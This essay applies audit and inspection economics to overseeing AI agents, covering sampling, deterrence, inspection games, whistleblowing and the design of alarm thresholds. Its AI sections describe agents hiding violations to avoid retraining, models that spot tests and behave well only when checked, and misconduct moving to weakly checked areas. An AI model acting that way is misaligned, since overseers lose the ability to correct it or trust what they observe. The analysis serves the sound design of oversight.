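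Sometimes, however, an inspection leads to the discovery of an error that the auditor missed. One client each of PwC, EY and KPMG corrected misstated accounts in connection with the 2024 inspections, according to the PwC report, PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). That is three of the 255 Big Four audits inspected that year. The true number of missed errors could be higher, since inspectors review only parts of each audit.

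Like OSHA, the PCAOB mostly targets cases that look risky, so the 8% doesn't describe a typical Big Four audit either. In 2025, it chose 48 audits by risk, 12 at random and 4 for special topics at each of the four firms. Of the 48 audits chosen at random across the four firms, at most one was deficient. One deficient audit in a random sample of 48 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 9.5%, so even the random audits leave a good deal of uncertainty.

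The fall from 20% to 8% may not be entirely due to better audits. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and the post puts the odds that chance explains the drop from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. The board also approved the four reports over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. This could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

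The public figures cannot show whether auditors made fewer mistakes, which would lower p, or inspectors overlooked or dropped more findings, which would lower d. Either change would reduce the published rate, because inspectors observe only p × d. A change in which audits were inspected is a less likely explanation, since the rate also fell among audits that the PCAOB did not choose by risk, from 12 of 59 in 2023 to at most one of 64 in 2025.

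### Rare disasters and clustered faults

Sampling is a weak defence against a single catastrophic act. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions and one of them deletes a customer database. A random sample of 2,995 actions has a 0.3% chance of including the deletion. For a 95% chance, the overseer would need to check 950,000 actions, and to prevent the deletion would have to check each one before it took effect. Auditors individually examine anything that could do serious damage by itself, but this works only if the overseer can recognise such actions in advance.

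A small sample without faults also proves little about rare harm. If an overseer checks 300 actions and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all actions are harmful, but in a million actions that could still mean nearly 10,000 harmful ones. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the overseer would need to check about three million actions and find no harm.

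The formula also fails if faults cluster and the overseer checks cases in batches. Suppose an agent has run 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and 1% of all actions are faulty. A random sample of 299 actions from all the sessions has a 95% chance of including a fault. Reading three whole sessions covers about as many actions and is more convenient. But if all the faults are in ten sessions, three sessions picked at random have only about a 3% chance of including one of those ten.

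Drawing actions individually solves that problem, but it does not help if the reviewer's mistakes cluster. A detection rate of 50% could mean that the reviewer has an even chance of noticing each fault, or that the reviewer always recognises half of the possible kinds of fault and never the rest. If 1% of actions are faulty, 598 checks give a 95% chance of finding a fault in the first situation. In the second, if all the faults are of one kind, the chance stays below 50% however many actions the reviewer checks. The second situation may be common with AI agents, because copies of the same model are likely to share faults. A second reviewer with different skills would then help more than another thousand checks by the first.

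A sample describes only the period and conditions it comes from. Executives, firms or AI agents may behave differently once they know about the checks, which would change the base rate. AS 2315 recommends selecting items from the whole period under audit, because a control that worked in spring may have lapsed by autumn. An AI agent can change faster. If its developer replaces the underlying model in February, a clean January sample is weak evidence of what the agent will do in March.

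## Do rare checks deter misconduct?

Checks can prevent misconduct without catching it. A manager has no reason to commit fraud if they expect to lose more from a possible check than they would gain from the fraud, even if the overseer checks only a few cases. The overseer can check fewer cases when the penalty is larger or when checks reveal the truth more often.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against what they can expect to lose. In the framework of Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, misconduct does not pay when

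q × d × F > g,

where q is the chance of a check, d is the detection rate, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the violation.

Suppose a purchasing manager could gain $10,000 (g) by steering a contract to a friend. The penalty, including the loss of the job, would cost the manager $200,000 (F), and a check reveals half of such cases (d = 0.5). To deter the manager, the overseer has to check more than 10% of contracts. If managers broke the rules anyway, checking 10% of contracts would catch only 5% of the violations. Checks can therefore strongly deter misconduct even if they would catch few violations.

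A poor detection rate weakens deterrence as much as low coverage does. If the overseer recognised only 13.6% of violations, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, it would have to check about 37% of contracts. At a detection rate of 5%, even checking every contract would only bring the manager to the break-even point.

Raising the penalty can replace checking only up to a point. In theory, doubling F halves the coverage needed, but a fine larger than the offender can pay adds no deterrence, and courts may hesitate to impose a punishment that seems disproportionate. Offenders also act on the chance of a check as they perceive it, which may differ from the true chance.

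Becker's condition cannot be the only reason firms comply. If OSHA inspected 0.5% of workplaces a year at random and never missed a serious violation, the average fine of $4,678 would cost a violator about $23 a year on average. Few hazards cost less than that to fix. Firms have other reasons to fix them, such as the cost of injuries, and a first offence may also bring closer scrutiny. In Winston Harrington's 1988 model, a regulator moves firms it has caught into a group it inspects more often. Firms then comply partly to stay out of that group, even if the first fine is small.

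### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the checking rate as given. In practice, an overseer may check less when it expects to find nothing, and the party it oversees may anticipate this. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which the two sides choose at the same time.

Let c be the cost of a check and B the value to the overseer of finding a violation. The average payoffs are:

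| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | Party: g − dF; overseer: dB − c | Party: g; overseer: 0 |
| Party complies | Party: 0; overseer: −c | Party: 0; overseer: 0 |

The table leaves out the harm a violation does to the overseer, because that harm is the same in both columns and so does not affect the decision to check.

Assume that the party would comply if it were sure to be checked (dF > g), and that a check would be worth its cost if the party were sure to violate the rules (dB > c). Then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always checks, the party complies, and the checks waste money. If the overseer then stops checking, the party starts to violate the rules, and checking becomes worthwhile again.

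The only equilibrium is one in which both sides vary their behaviour unpredictably. The party is willing to do so only if violating and complying are equally good, which means g − qdF = 0, or

q = g ÷ (dF).

The overseer must likewise be indifferent between checking and not checking. If p is the base rate, here the share of cases in which the party violates, then pdB − c = 0, or

p = c ÷ (dB).

With the purchasing manager's numbers, the overseer checks 10% of contracts. If a check costs 2 and a found violation is worth 100, managers violate in 4% of cases (2 ÷ (0.5 × 100)). Doubling the penalty to 400 cuts the checking rate to 5% but leaves violations at 4%. A heavier penalty makes violations less attractive, so the overseer can check less often, until violations are as attractive as before. Cheaper or more accurate checks reduce violations. If checks caught every violation in the contracts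 they covered, the violation rate would fall to 2%.

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in a 1990 paper titled "Penalty has no impact on crime". *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls it a paradox that undermines deterrence policy, and proposes a solution based on how behaviour evolves in a population of limited size. The formula also implies that violations become less common when overseers gain more from finding them, but Andreozzi (2004) derives the opposite from a version of the game in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*.

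The result depends on assumptions that often fail. If the overseer values catching serious offences more, and these carry heavier penalties, B rises with F and violations fall. The result also assumes that the overseer can check as often as the equilibrium requires. Suppose the budget covers only 8% of contracts. With a penalty of 200, the expected loss is 8, less than the gain of 10, so every manager violates. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 16, and the violation rate drops from 100% to the equilibrium level of 4%. Penalties can therefore matter a great deal when the overseer is as short of time as most boards and regulators are.

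### Committing to a checking rate

An overseer can do better than this equilibrium by announcing a checking rate and keeping to it. In the example, a rate just above 10% means that managers lose more than they gain, on average, from any violation, so they stop. Raising the penalty also becomes useful again, because doubling it lets the overseer halve the checks without increasing violations.

Suppose each violation costs the overseer 50. Without commitment, violations occur in 4% of cases and cost an average of 2 per contract, while the checks save only as much as they cost. With commitment, the overseer pays only for the checks. Checking about 10% of contracts at 2 per check costs about 0.2 per contract.

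It is hard to keep a promise to carry out checks. Once everyone complies, each check costs money and finds nothing, so anyone reviewing the budget will be tempted to cut the checks. If the overseen parties notice, violations return. A legal mandate, such as California's rule on random inspections, can protect the checks, and so can a public lottery. Solan and Zhao (2017) assume this ability to commit in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, which models an inspector who watches two parties but can visit only one in each period. The inspector commits to a strategy first, and the parties respond to it.

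### Random and announced checks

An overseer can commit to a rate of checks without revealing which cases it will check. In a 1979 model by the economist Robert Townsend, a lender can learn a borrower's income only by paying for a check. If the lender must decide in advance exactly which reports to check, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender checks only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that the lender can generally do better by checking such claims at random.

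The saving can be large. Suppose a borrower owes 50, a check costs 5 and always reveals the truth, and a borrower caught lying loses access to future credit worth 500. Checking every claim costs 5 per claim. Checking slightly more than 10% of claims also makes lying unprofitable and costs about 0.5 per claim on average.

Random timing also helps an overseer who can make only a fixed number of visits. If a factory's managers know that inspectors come once a year, they can relax their standards as soon as the inspectors leave. They can't safely do that if the inspectors might return the next week.

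Sometimes, however, an overseer deters more misconduct by revealing where it will look. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams with police patrols. If police are scarce and keep their positions secret, the chance of a fine may be too low to slow drivers down anywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers at least slow down in those places. Lazear recommends telling students exactly what a test will cover if learning is hard for them, because they may not study if the test could cover anything.

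In the purchasing example, whether the overseer should name the departments it might check depends on how many checks it can make. Suppose the company has 100 departments, each with one contract, and the overseer can check five. If it picks them at random and in secret, each department has a 5% chance of being checked, which is below the 10% needed to deter violations, so all 100 managers violate. If it names the five departments, those five comply. If it instead names 49 departments and checks five of them at random, each faces a 10.2% chance and all 49 comply. Police use a similar method when they publicise a crackdown on speeding in one area. With 11 checks, the overseer should name no departments, since a secret draw from all 100 deters everyone.

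The managers in this example are identical, so they all change their minds at the same checking rate. Real people differ in what they could gain and in how likely they think a check is, so misconduct should fall more gradually as the checking rate rises. Field experiments are needed to measure how much it falls.

### Road audits in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with public money. A typical project cost about $9,000 and normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

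To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. He used other surveys to find local prices and wages. He then compared what each village reported spending with what its road should have cost to calculate the share of money missing. Some material always disappears during construction, so he also built four short test roads to estimate how much is lost without theft.

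Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, a fall of almost a third. Other ways of analysing the data gave falls of 5 to 9 percentage points, and the lowest of these estimates could be due to chance. The effect was about the same in villages that auditors had visited during construction and in those still waiting for their only audit, so officials seem to have responded to the threat of an audit.

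Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Since q was already 100%, the explanation has to lie in the other parts of Becker's condition. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt, and problems of that kind rarely give prosecutors enough to prove theft. The penalty was also often weak. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report, the estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6%.

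The audits were worth their cost. Each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. But the experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed audit, so it provides little evidence about how well rare audits work. Olken suggests that a chance of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has tested much rarer audits. Since 2003, its federal audit agency has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to examine how the municipality spent federal money. The agency publishes the reports and passes them to police and prosecutors. On average, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of selection in each draw. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

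*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before. Because a lottery chose both groups, they should have been similar apart from the earlier audit. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities that had been audited before, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

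The rules excluded an audited municipality from the next few lotteries, so an audit did not raise the chance of another one. Avis and colleagues think that mayors were unsure how common audits would be, since the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, and that an audit made the threat seem more real. Evidence from neighbouring municipalities supports this. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

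Audits also made a police operation or a conviction of the mayor about 20% more likely. In the researchers' model, mayors' fear of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and the threat of being voted out played a smaller part.

The 7.9% figure measures the effect of a past audit, but not the lottery's effect on mayors who had never been audited. An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues summarise, comes closer to measuring how the threat of an audit changes behaviour. In May 2009 the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. That raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to about 25%, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

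In the Indonesian experiment, raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% cut missing money by about 30%. In the Brazilian one, raising it from 5% to 25% cut bad purchases by about 20%. The experiments measured different things, but their results fit Olken's suggestion that the first increases in coverage achieve the most. They also suggest that rare audits reduce misconduct moderately and seldom eliminate it.

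### Misconduct that moves

People who expect a check can also move their misconduct to where the overseer doesn't look. The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and roads, but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay than in other villages. Overall, 30% of households had someone working on it. Olken found no similar increase for people with many other social ties, which makes favouritism a more likely explanation than relatives being reliable workers.

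Something similar may have happened in Brazil. In *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption*, Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2021) found that water companies in municipalities drawn for an audit used about 4.5% more labour than those in other municipalities, after adjusting for how much service they provided. The increase appeared only in publicly owned companies, and it was smaller where a regional company ran the service and the mayor had less say over hiring. Mayors may have handed out jobs instead of stealing money, though the study did not observe who got the jobs or why.

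Misconduct can also move elsewhere. *The Dark Side of the Contract* (Lichand and Fernandes, 2019) followed individual public contracts in the state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015, counting a contract as over-invoiced if the bills exceeded the budgeted amount. Over-invoicing became at least 29% less likely where the local officials had experienced an audit but the supplier had not. It became at least 47% more likely where the supplier had experienced an audit in another municipality but the local officials had not. Suppliers seem to have taken their business to officials who feared audits less.

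If this movement is ignored, the audits appear to have made over-invoicing about 6% less likely. When Lichand and Fernandes counted it, they found a 0.65% increase instead, so the audits brought no net improvement. Officials who had been through an audit also spent less, perhaps because they feared an honest mistake would look like corruption, and some health services got worse.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 7.9% fall. Avis and colleagues looked for displacement and found no sign that mayors had switched to other types of corruption or moved spending to other sectors. But they did not follow suppliers, and if suppliers took corruption into municipalities in the comparison group, the true benefit was smaller than 7.9%. The São Paulo study also has weaknesses, since it covers one state and a bill can exceed its budget for honest reasons. The lottery probably reduced corruption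 in the places it reached, but its effect on the national total is uncertain.

Chile's audits concentrated on one kind of purchase, which made it easier to avoid scrutiny by switching to another. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2019), auditors made more than twice as many checks on purchases by auction as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many breaches. Public bodies responded by holding fewer auctions and awarding more contracts directly, which surprised the audit agency. Some of them may have had nothing to hide, since auctions gave auditors more rules to check. Auctions are usually more open and competitive than direct contracts, so the audits discouraged the behaviour that the agency wanted to encourage.

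An overseer can limit displacement by giving every type of case and every location some chance of a check. It should also measure total misconduct where it can, because a fall in the places it checks may only mean that the misconduct has moved.

### Deterring an AI agent

Officials in Indonesia and Brazil could lose elections, their reputations and sometimes their freedom. Nobody can fine an AI agent, and whether the prospect of retraining or withdrawal from use deters it depends on how its developer built it.

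During training, Becker's condition can apply even to an agent that doesn't fear punishment. Suppose a developer checks a random share of the agent's practice tasks and gives a low score whenever it finds a violation. Training strengthens the behaviour that earns the highest average score, so a violation becomes less common if q × d × F, where F is the lost score, exceeds the extra score it earns. But if reviewers hardly ever recognise a certain kind of violation, its d is close to zero, and training may reinforce it. Misconduct would then move to where the checks are weakest, as it did in Indonesia, without the agent planning it.

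After training, checks can deter an agent only if it anticipates them and cares about their consequences. If it is indifferent to retraining and withdrawal, F is zero and no amount of checking will deter it, although checks can still find faults for the developer to repair. An agent that wants to avoid retraining might behave better when it expects a check, but it would also have a reason to hide its violations, which would lower the detection rate. Developers may therefore be safer with agents that accept correction than with agents that try to avoid it.

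Penalties can still work on the companies that build and use AI agents. For a company, g is what it saves by testing less or granting an agent wider permissions. Rare checks may be quite effective here because one model can run as thousands of copies. If copies of a model commit 1,000 violations, and the overseer checks 1% of cases and detects half of the violations it checks, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. A company that would have to withdraw the model after a single discovery therefore faces a much greater risk than a manager who steers one contract to a friend.

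Deterrence also requires that the agent cannot tell a check from ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This weakens deterrence only when the suspicions are accurate, and an agent that wrongly suspects a test during real work may behave better as a result. Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks are tests and the agent recognises 18 of them. Only two of the other 82 tasks are tests, so the chance of a check on one of those tasks is about 2.4% instead of 20%. With the purchasing manager's numbers, the expected penalty for a violation on one of them falls from 20 to 2.4, well below the gain of 10. The agent would also behave well in nearly every test, which would mislead the overseer about its ordinary conduct.

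Making tests more realistic would help, but an overseer can avoid part of the problem by reviewing real work. If the overseer picks completed tasks at random and reads their records, the agent cannot predict from a task whether it will be reviewed. The agent may still know which of its actions leave no record.

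## Who should raise the alarm, and how many alarms can an overseer handle?

Other people often notice faults before an overseer does. A machinist knows that a safety guard is missing, and a supplier may wonder why a competitor keeps winning contracts at higher prices. Listening to them saves the overseer the work of searching, but the overseer then has to decide which reports to believe and which deserve time. AI monitors make that decision harder because they can send a reviewer hundreds of alarms a day.

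### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that the US Congress preferred "fire-alarm" to "police-patrol" oversight of federal agencies. They were replying to political scientists who complained that Congress neglected its duty to oversee the agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions, and it looks into the cases they complain about.

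The main argument for alarms is that they save the overseer work. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that takes few or none of the overseer's resources. Suppose 1% of an agency's decisions break the rules and one complaint in four is justified. To find one violation, Congress would have to examine about 100 decisions in a random patrol but only about four complaints. Alarms can also deter violations, since an agency that expects complaints has a reason to avoid causing them.

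McCubbins and Schwartz add that laws often state their goals vaguely. If a law tells an agency to act in the public interest, someone reading a sample of its decisions may not be able to tell which ones break the law. A complaint at least shows who objects and why.

Fire-alarm oversight leaves much of the work of watching an agency to the people who complain. A large company can pay lawyers to follow everything the agency does, but if a million customers each lose a dollar, none of them has much reason to do the same. Congress may therefore hear much more about small harms to organised groups than about larger harms to everyone else.

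### When to believe an alarm

People who complain may also have something to gain from misleading the overseer. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models a legislature that must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing whether it would improve on current policy. An informed outsider tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse, but may be lying. The legislature can also investigate, but doing so takes resources.

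The legislature can learn from the outsider only if at least one of four conditions holds: the outsider faces a penalty for lying, the outsider probably wants the same outcome as the legislature, someone else may be able to verify the claim, or an informed person has made a visible sacrifice by acting. Strengthening any of these conditions never reduces what the legislature can learn.

If the penalty for a proven lie is t and the overseer checks a claim with probability v, lying costs t × v on average. Suppose a firm would gain $10,000 if a regulator wrongly closed a competitor's production line. If the penalty is $100,000 and the regulator checks one report in five, a lie would cost the firm $20,000 on average, so the firm has no financial reason to lie. A firm that stood to gain $50,000 would still lie. The regulator therefore can't take every report as true, but it can rule out lies by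 anyone with less than $20,000 to gain.

In the model, making a proposal takes effort from the agency, so the legislature can infer that the agency wants a change large enough to justify that effort. By similar reasoning, a signed report from a worker who could lose their job is stronger evidence than an anonymous one from a person with nothing at stake.

Lupia and McCubbins suggest that overseers can get claims verified by hearing from opposing sides, since each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims. For example, a union and an employer can check each other's account of an accident. This works best on issues that matter to several well-informed groups.

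Even an honest informant can raise too many alarms. Cameron and Gordon give an example from the US courts of appeals, where three judges usually decide a case together. A dissent by one of them can alert the Supreme Court that the other two have departed from its doctrine. But a judge with extreme views may dissent over departures too small for the Supreme Court to want to correct, and the Court may then start to ignore that judge's dissents.

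### Faults that nobody reports

The most serious objection to fire alarms is that some victims don't know they have been harmed. When a firm bribes an official, for example, both benefit, and the taxpayers who lose don't know about it. If an AI agent sends a customer's private records to the wrong company, the customer and the agent's user may never find out.

Complaints can also be one-sided. Cameron and Gordon summarise work by the economist Canice Prendergast on officials who hand out benefits. Clients complain when an official refuses them something, but keep quiet when they get something they should not have. Cameron and Gordon compare these clients to students, who protest unexpectedly low grades but never high ones. Similarly, an inventor will contest a wrongful refusal but has no reason to report that their own patent is invalid. A patent office that judged its examiners by applicants'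 complaints would encourage them to grant too many patents.

The number of alarms also depends on how many people are watching. Seifter (2018) finds that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and the shrinking state-level media follow them less closely. A state agency that attracts few complaints may be doing well, or few people may be watching it. An overseer can find out which by checking a random sample of cases that nobody has complained about.

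### Who uncovers fraud

Tips uncover fraud within organisations more often than any other method. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. External audits uncovered no more than 3%, although 83% of the organisations had outside auditors check their financial statements. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

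These percentages cover only frauds that someone discovered and an examiner investigated. Fraud that produces no tips and that auditors seldom notice will hardly appear in the data, so tips may uncover much less than 43% of all fraud.

Tips also tend to come late. Frauds found through a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with 7 months for those found by automated monitoring of transactions and 6 for those found by surveillance. Monitoring may be suited to frauds that leave an early trace, so more of it might not uncover the others sooner.

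Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel lost a median of $100,000 to each fraud, compared with $150,000 at organisations without one, and their frauds lasted 11 months instead of 17. But organisations that set up hotlines probably have other good controls too, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, removed those that looked frivolous and kept 216 cases. For each case, they gathered about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

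In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's board or management exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is responsible for enforcing the law on such frauds, exposed 7%. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%, probably because exposing a bigger scandal helps a reporter's career more.

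Employees' share is much lower here than in the ACFE data partly because Dyck and colleagues left out frauds that companies uncovered internally, which would include many that employees reported. Some employees may also have secretly tipped off journalists who then got the credit.

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily each group can get information. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while securities regulators and lawyers have to search for it among thousands of honest companies. An overseer with little time therefore has good reason to make reporting easy for people who already have the information.

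### What whistleblowers risk and gain

Many people who know about a fraud have strong reasons to stay silent. Employees kept their names hidden in 45% of the cases they exposed. In 82% of the cases with named employees, the employee was allegedly fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many said they would not expose a fraud again. Auditors who exposed a fraud were also more likely to lose the client than auditors who did not.

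Money seems to persuade some people to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays for much of the treatment, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million. By contrast, they found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

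In a 2010 research summary, Dyck and colleagues recommend extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general, citing healthcare as evidence that this need not produce too many frivolous suits. Rewards within organisations look less promising. Only 14% of the organisations in the ACFE report offered them, and the median loss at those organisations was 7% lower than at the others. These rewards may be much smaller than a share of a government settlement, but the ACFE figures don't include their size.

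### Passing problems upward

An alarm often goes first to someone with limited authority. According to ACFE, whistleblowers who report to a person in the organisation most often choose their direct supervisor (32%), who then has to deal with the problem or report it to someone more senior.

Economists model such organisations as knowledge-based hierarchies. Workers at the bottom learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who can solve rarer or harder ones. This avoids training every worker to solve rare problems that most of them would never meet, and it keeps routine cases from taking up the specialists' time.

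Suppose each reviewer handles 100 cases a day and escalates five to a specialist, who can resolve 50 a day. One specialist can then support ten reviewers. If training lets reviewers resolve half of the cases they used to escalate, the specialist can support 20. A company with 20 reviewers should therefore compare the cost of training them all with the cost of hiring a second specialist.

This arrangement works only if the people at the bottom recognise which problems they cannot solve. In Dissanayake's experiment, most participants who handed over faulty code were confident it was right, so they would have had no reason to ask for help. A hierarchy can therefore handle difficult cases well and still miss a serious fault that looks routine.

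AI agents also fail to act on evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record showed signs of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of these cases the agents did nothing about them. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response fixed it. An AI model classified the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs that an alarm rescued. But in many of these runs, as at Silicon Valley Bank, the overseer needed to respond better to existing warnings more than it needed new ones.

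### When is a case worth escalating?

Escalating a case makes sense if the harm a review can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. Let p now be the chance that this particular action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm in time, H the size of the harm and c the cost of a review. The overseer should escalate if

p × d × H > c, or p > c ÷ (d × H).

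Suppose a review takes two minutes of a developer's time and costs $2. The lowest probability of harm that justifies a review is then:

| Size of the harm | Reviewer recognises 60% | Reviewer recognises 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 17% | 74% |
| $1,000 | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.007% | 0.03% |

The size of the possible harm matters most in deciding whether an action needs review. A formatting mistake that costs $20 to fix deserves a review only if it is fairly likely, but an action that could do $50,000 of damage deserves one even if the chance is one in 15,000. A single probability threshold for all actions would send people too many trivial cases or too few serious ones.

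The table also shows that an overseer should escalate fewer cases to a poor reviewer, because each review prevents less harm. The overseer can still block the other actions without a review. Suppose an action is worth $30 to the user and has a 0.1% chance of doing $50,000 of damage, for an expected harm of $50. Allowing it without a review loses $20 on average. A reviewer who recognises 60% of harmful actions, and never refuses a harmless one, reduces the expected harm to $20. After paying $2 for the review, the user is still $8 better off. With a reviewer who recognises only 13.6%, the expected harm is still $43, so the overseer should block the action.

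The cost c should include the delay to the user and whatever else the reviewer could have done with the time. For a two-minute review, c is small on a quiet day, but if a hundred other cases are waiting, the review may mean nobody gets to a more dangerous one.

### Why most alarms can be false

AI monitors can estimate the risk of every action, but even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its alarms will be real.

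This percentage is the monitor's precision, which in general is

precision = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Here p is the base rate, d is the monitor's detection rate and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Because nearly all the actions are harmless, reducing f improves precision much more than raising d does. Raising d to 100% would give a precision of only 2%, while reducing f to 1% instead would give 8%, with about 109 alarms.

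Tests can overstate a monitor's precision, because harmful actions are usually far more common in tests than in real work. If half the actions in a test were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 95%. A company that expected similar precision in practice would hire far too few reviewers, or its reviewers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The monitor can still be useful despite its low precision. If a careful review takes 33 seconds, as with the most informative prompts in Hossain's experiment, people would need about 92 hours to review all 10,000 actions. Reviewing only the 509 alarms would take less than five hours and cover nine of the ten harmful actions. If each review costs $2 and the reviewer recognises 60% of harmful actions, checking the alarms is worthwhile when the average harmful action does more than about $190 of damage.

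The same arithmetic applies to managers who look for signs of fraud. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as an unusually close relationship with a supplier. But suppose that 1% of employees commit fraud and 20% of honest employees show at least one of these signs. Among 1,000 employees, about 8 fraudsters and 198 honest people would show a sign, so if an investigator questioned them all, about 96% of those questioned would be honest.

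Doctors have dealt with frequent false alarms for decades. Prescribing software warns them about problems such as allergies and drug interactions, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been justified, because an alert can be correct in general but irrelevant to the patient. But, as the judge in the Boeing case worried, if everything counts as a red flag, nothing does, and doctors who are used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

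An overseer cannot tell from the override rate whether reviewers are checking alarms carefully. In the example with 509 alarms, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98% of the time but catch no faults. To find out, the overseer has to check some of the dismissed alarms, or insert a few known faults and count how many the reviewers notice.

### A reviewer who tires

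So far, the reviewer's detection rate has stayed the same however many cases arrive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who gets worse with each case after a certain number. An automatic guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and escalates those that reach a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer judges the first C cases perfectly. At case number n beyond that, the chance of recognising a dangerous action is

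1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 20%.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer recognises 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th case, and only 20% from the 65th case onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too few actions, it lets some dangerous ones run without review. If it escalates too many, the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive, and approves them. Turan tried different thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest through:

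| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer judges about 60 of them at the lowest level of reliability. At the safest escalation rate, the guard escalates 80 actions, and the reviewer judges only about 15 at that level.

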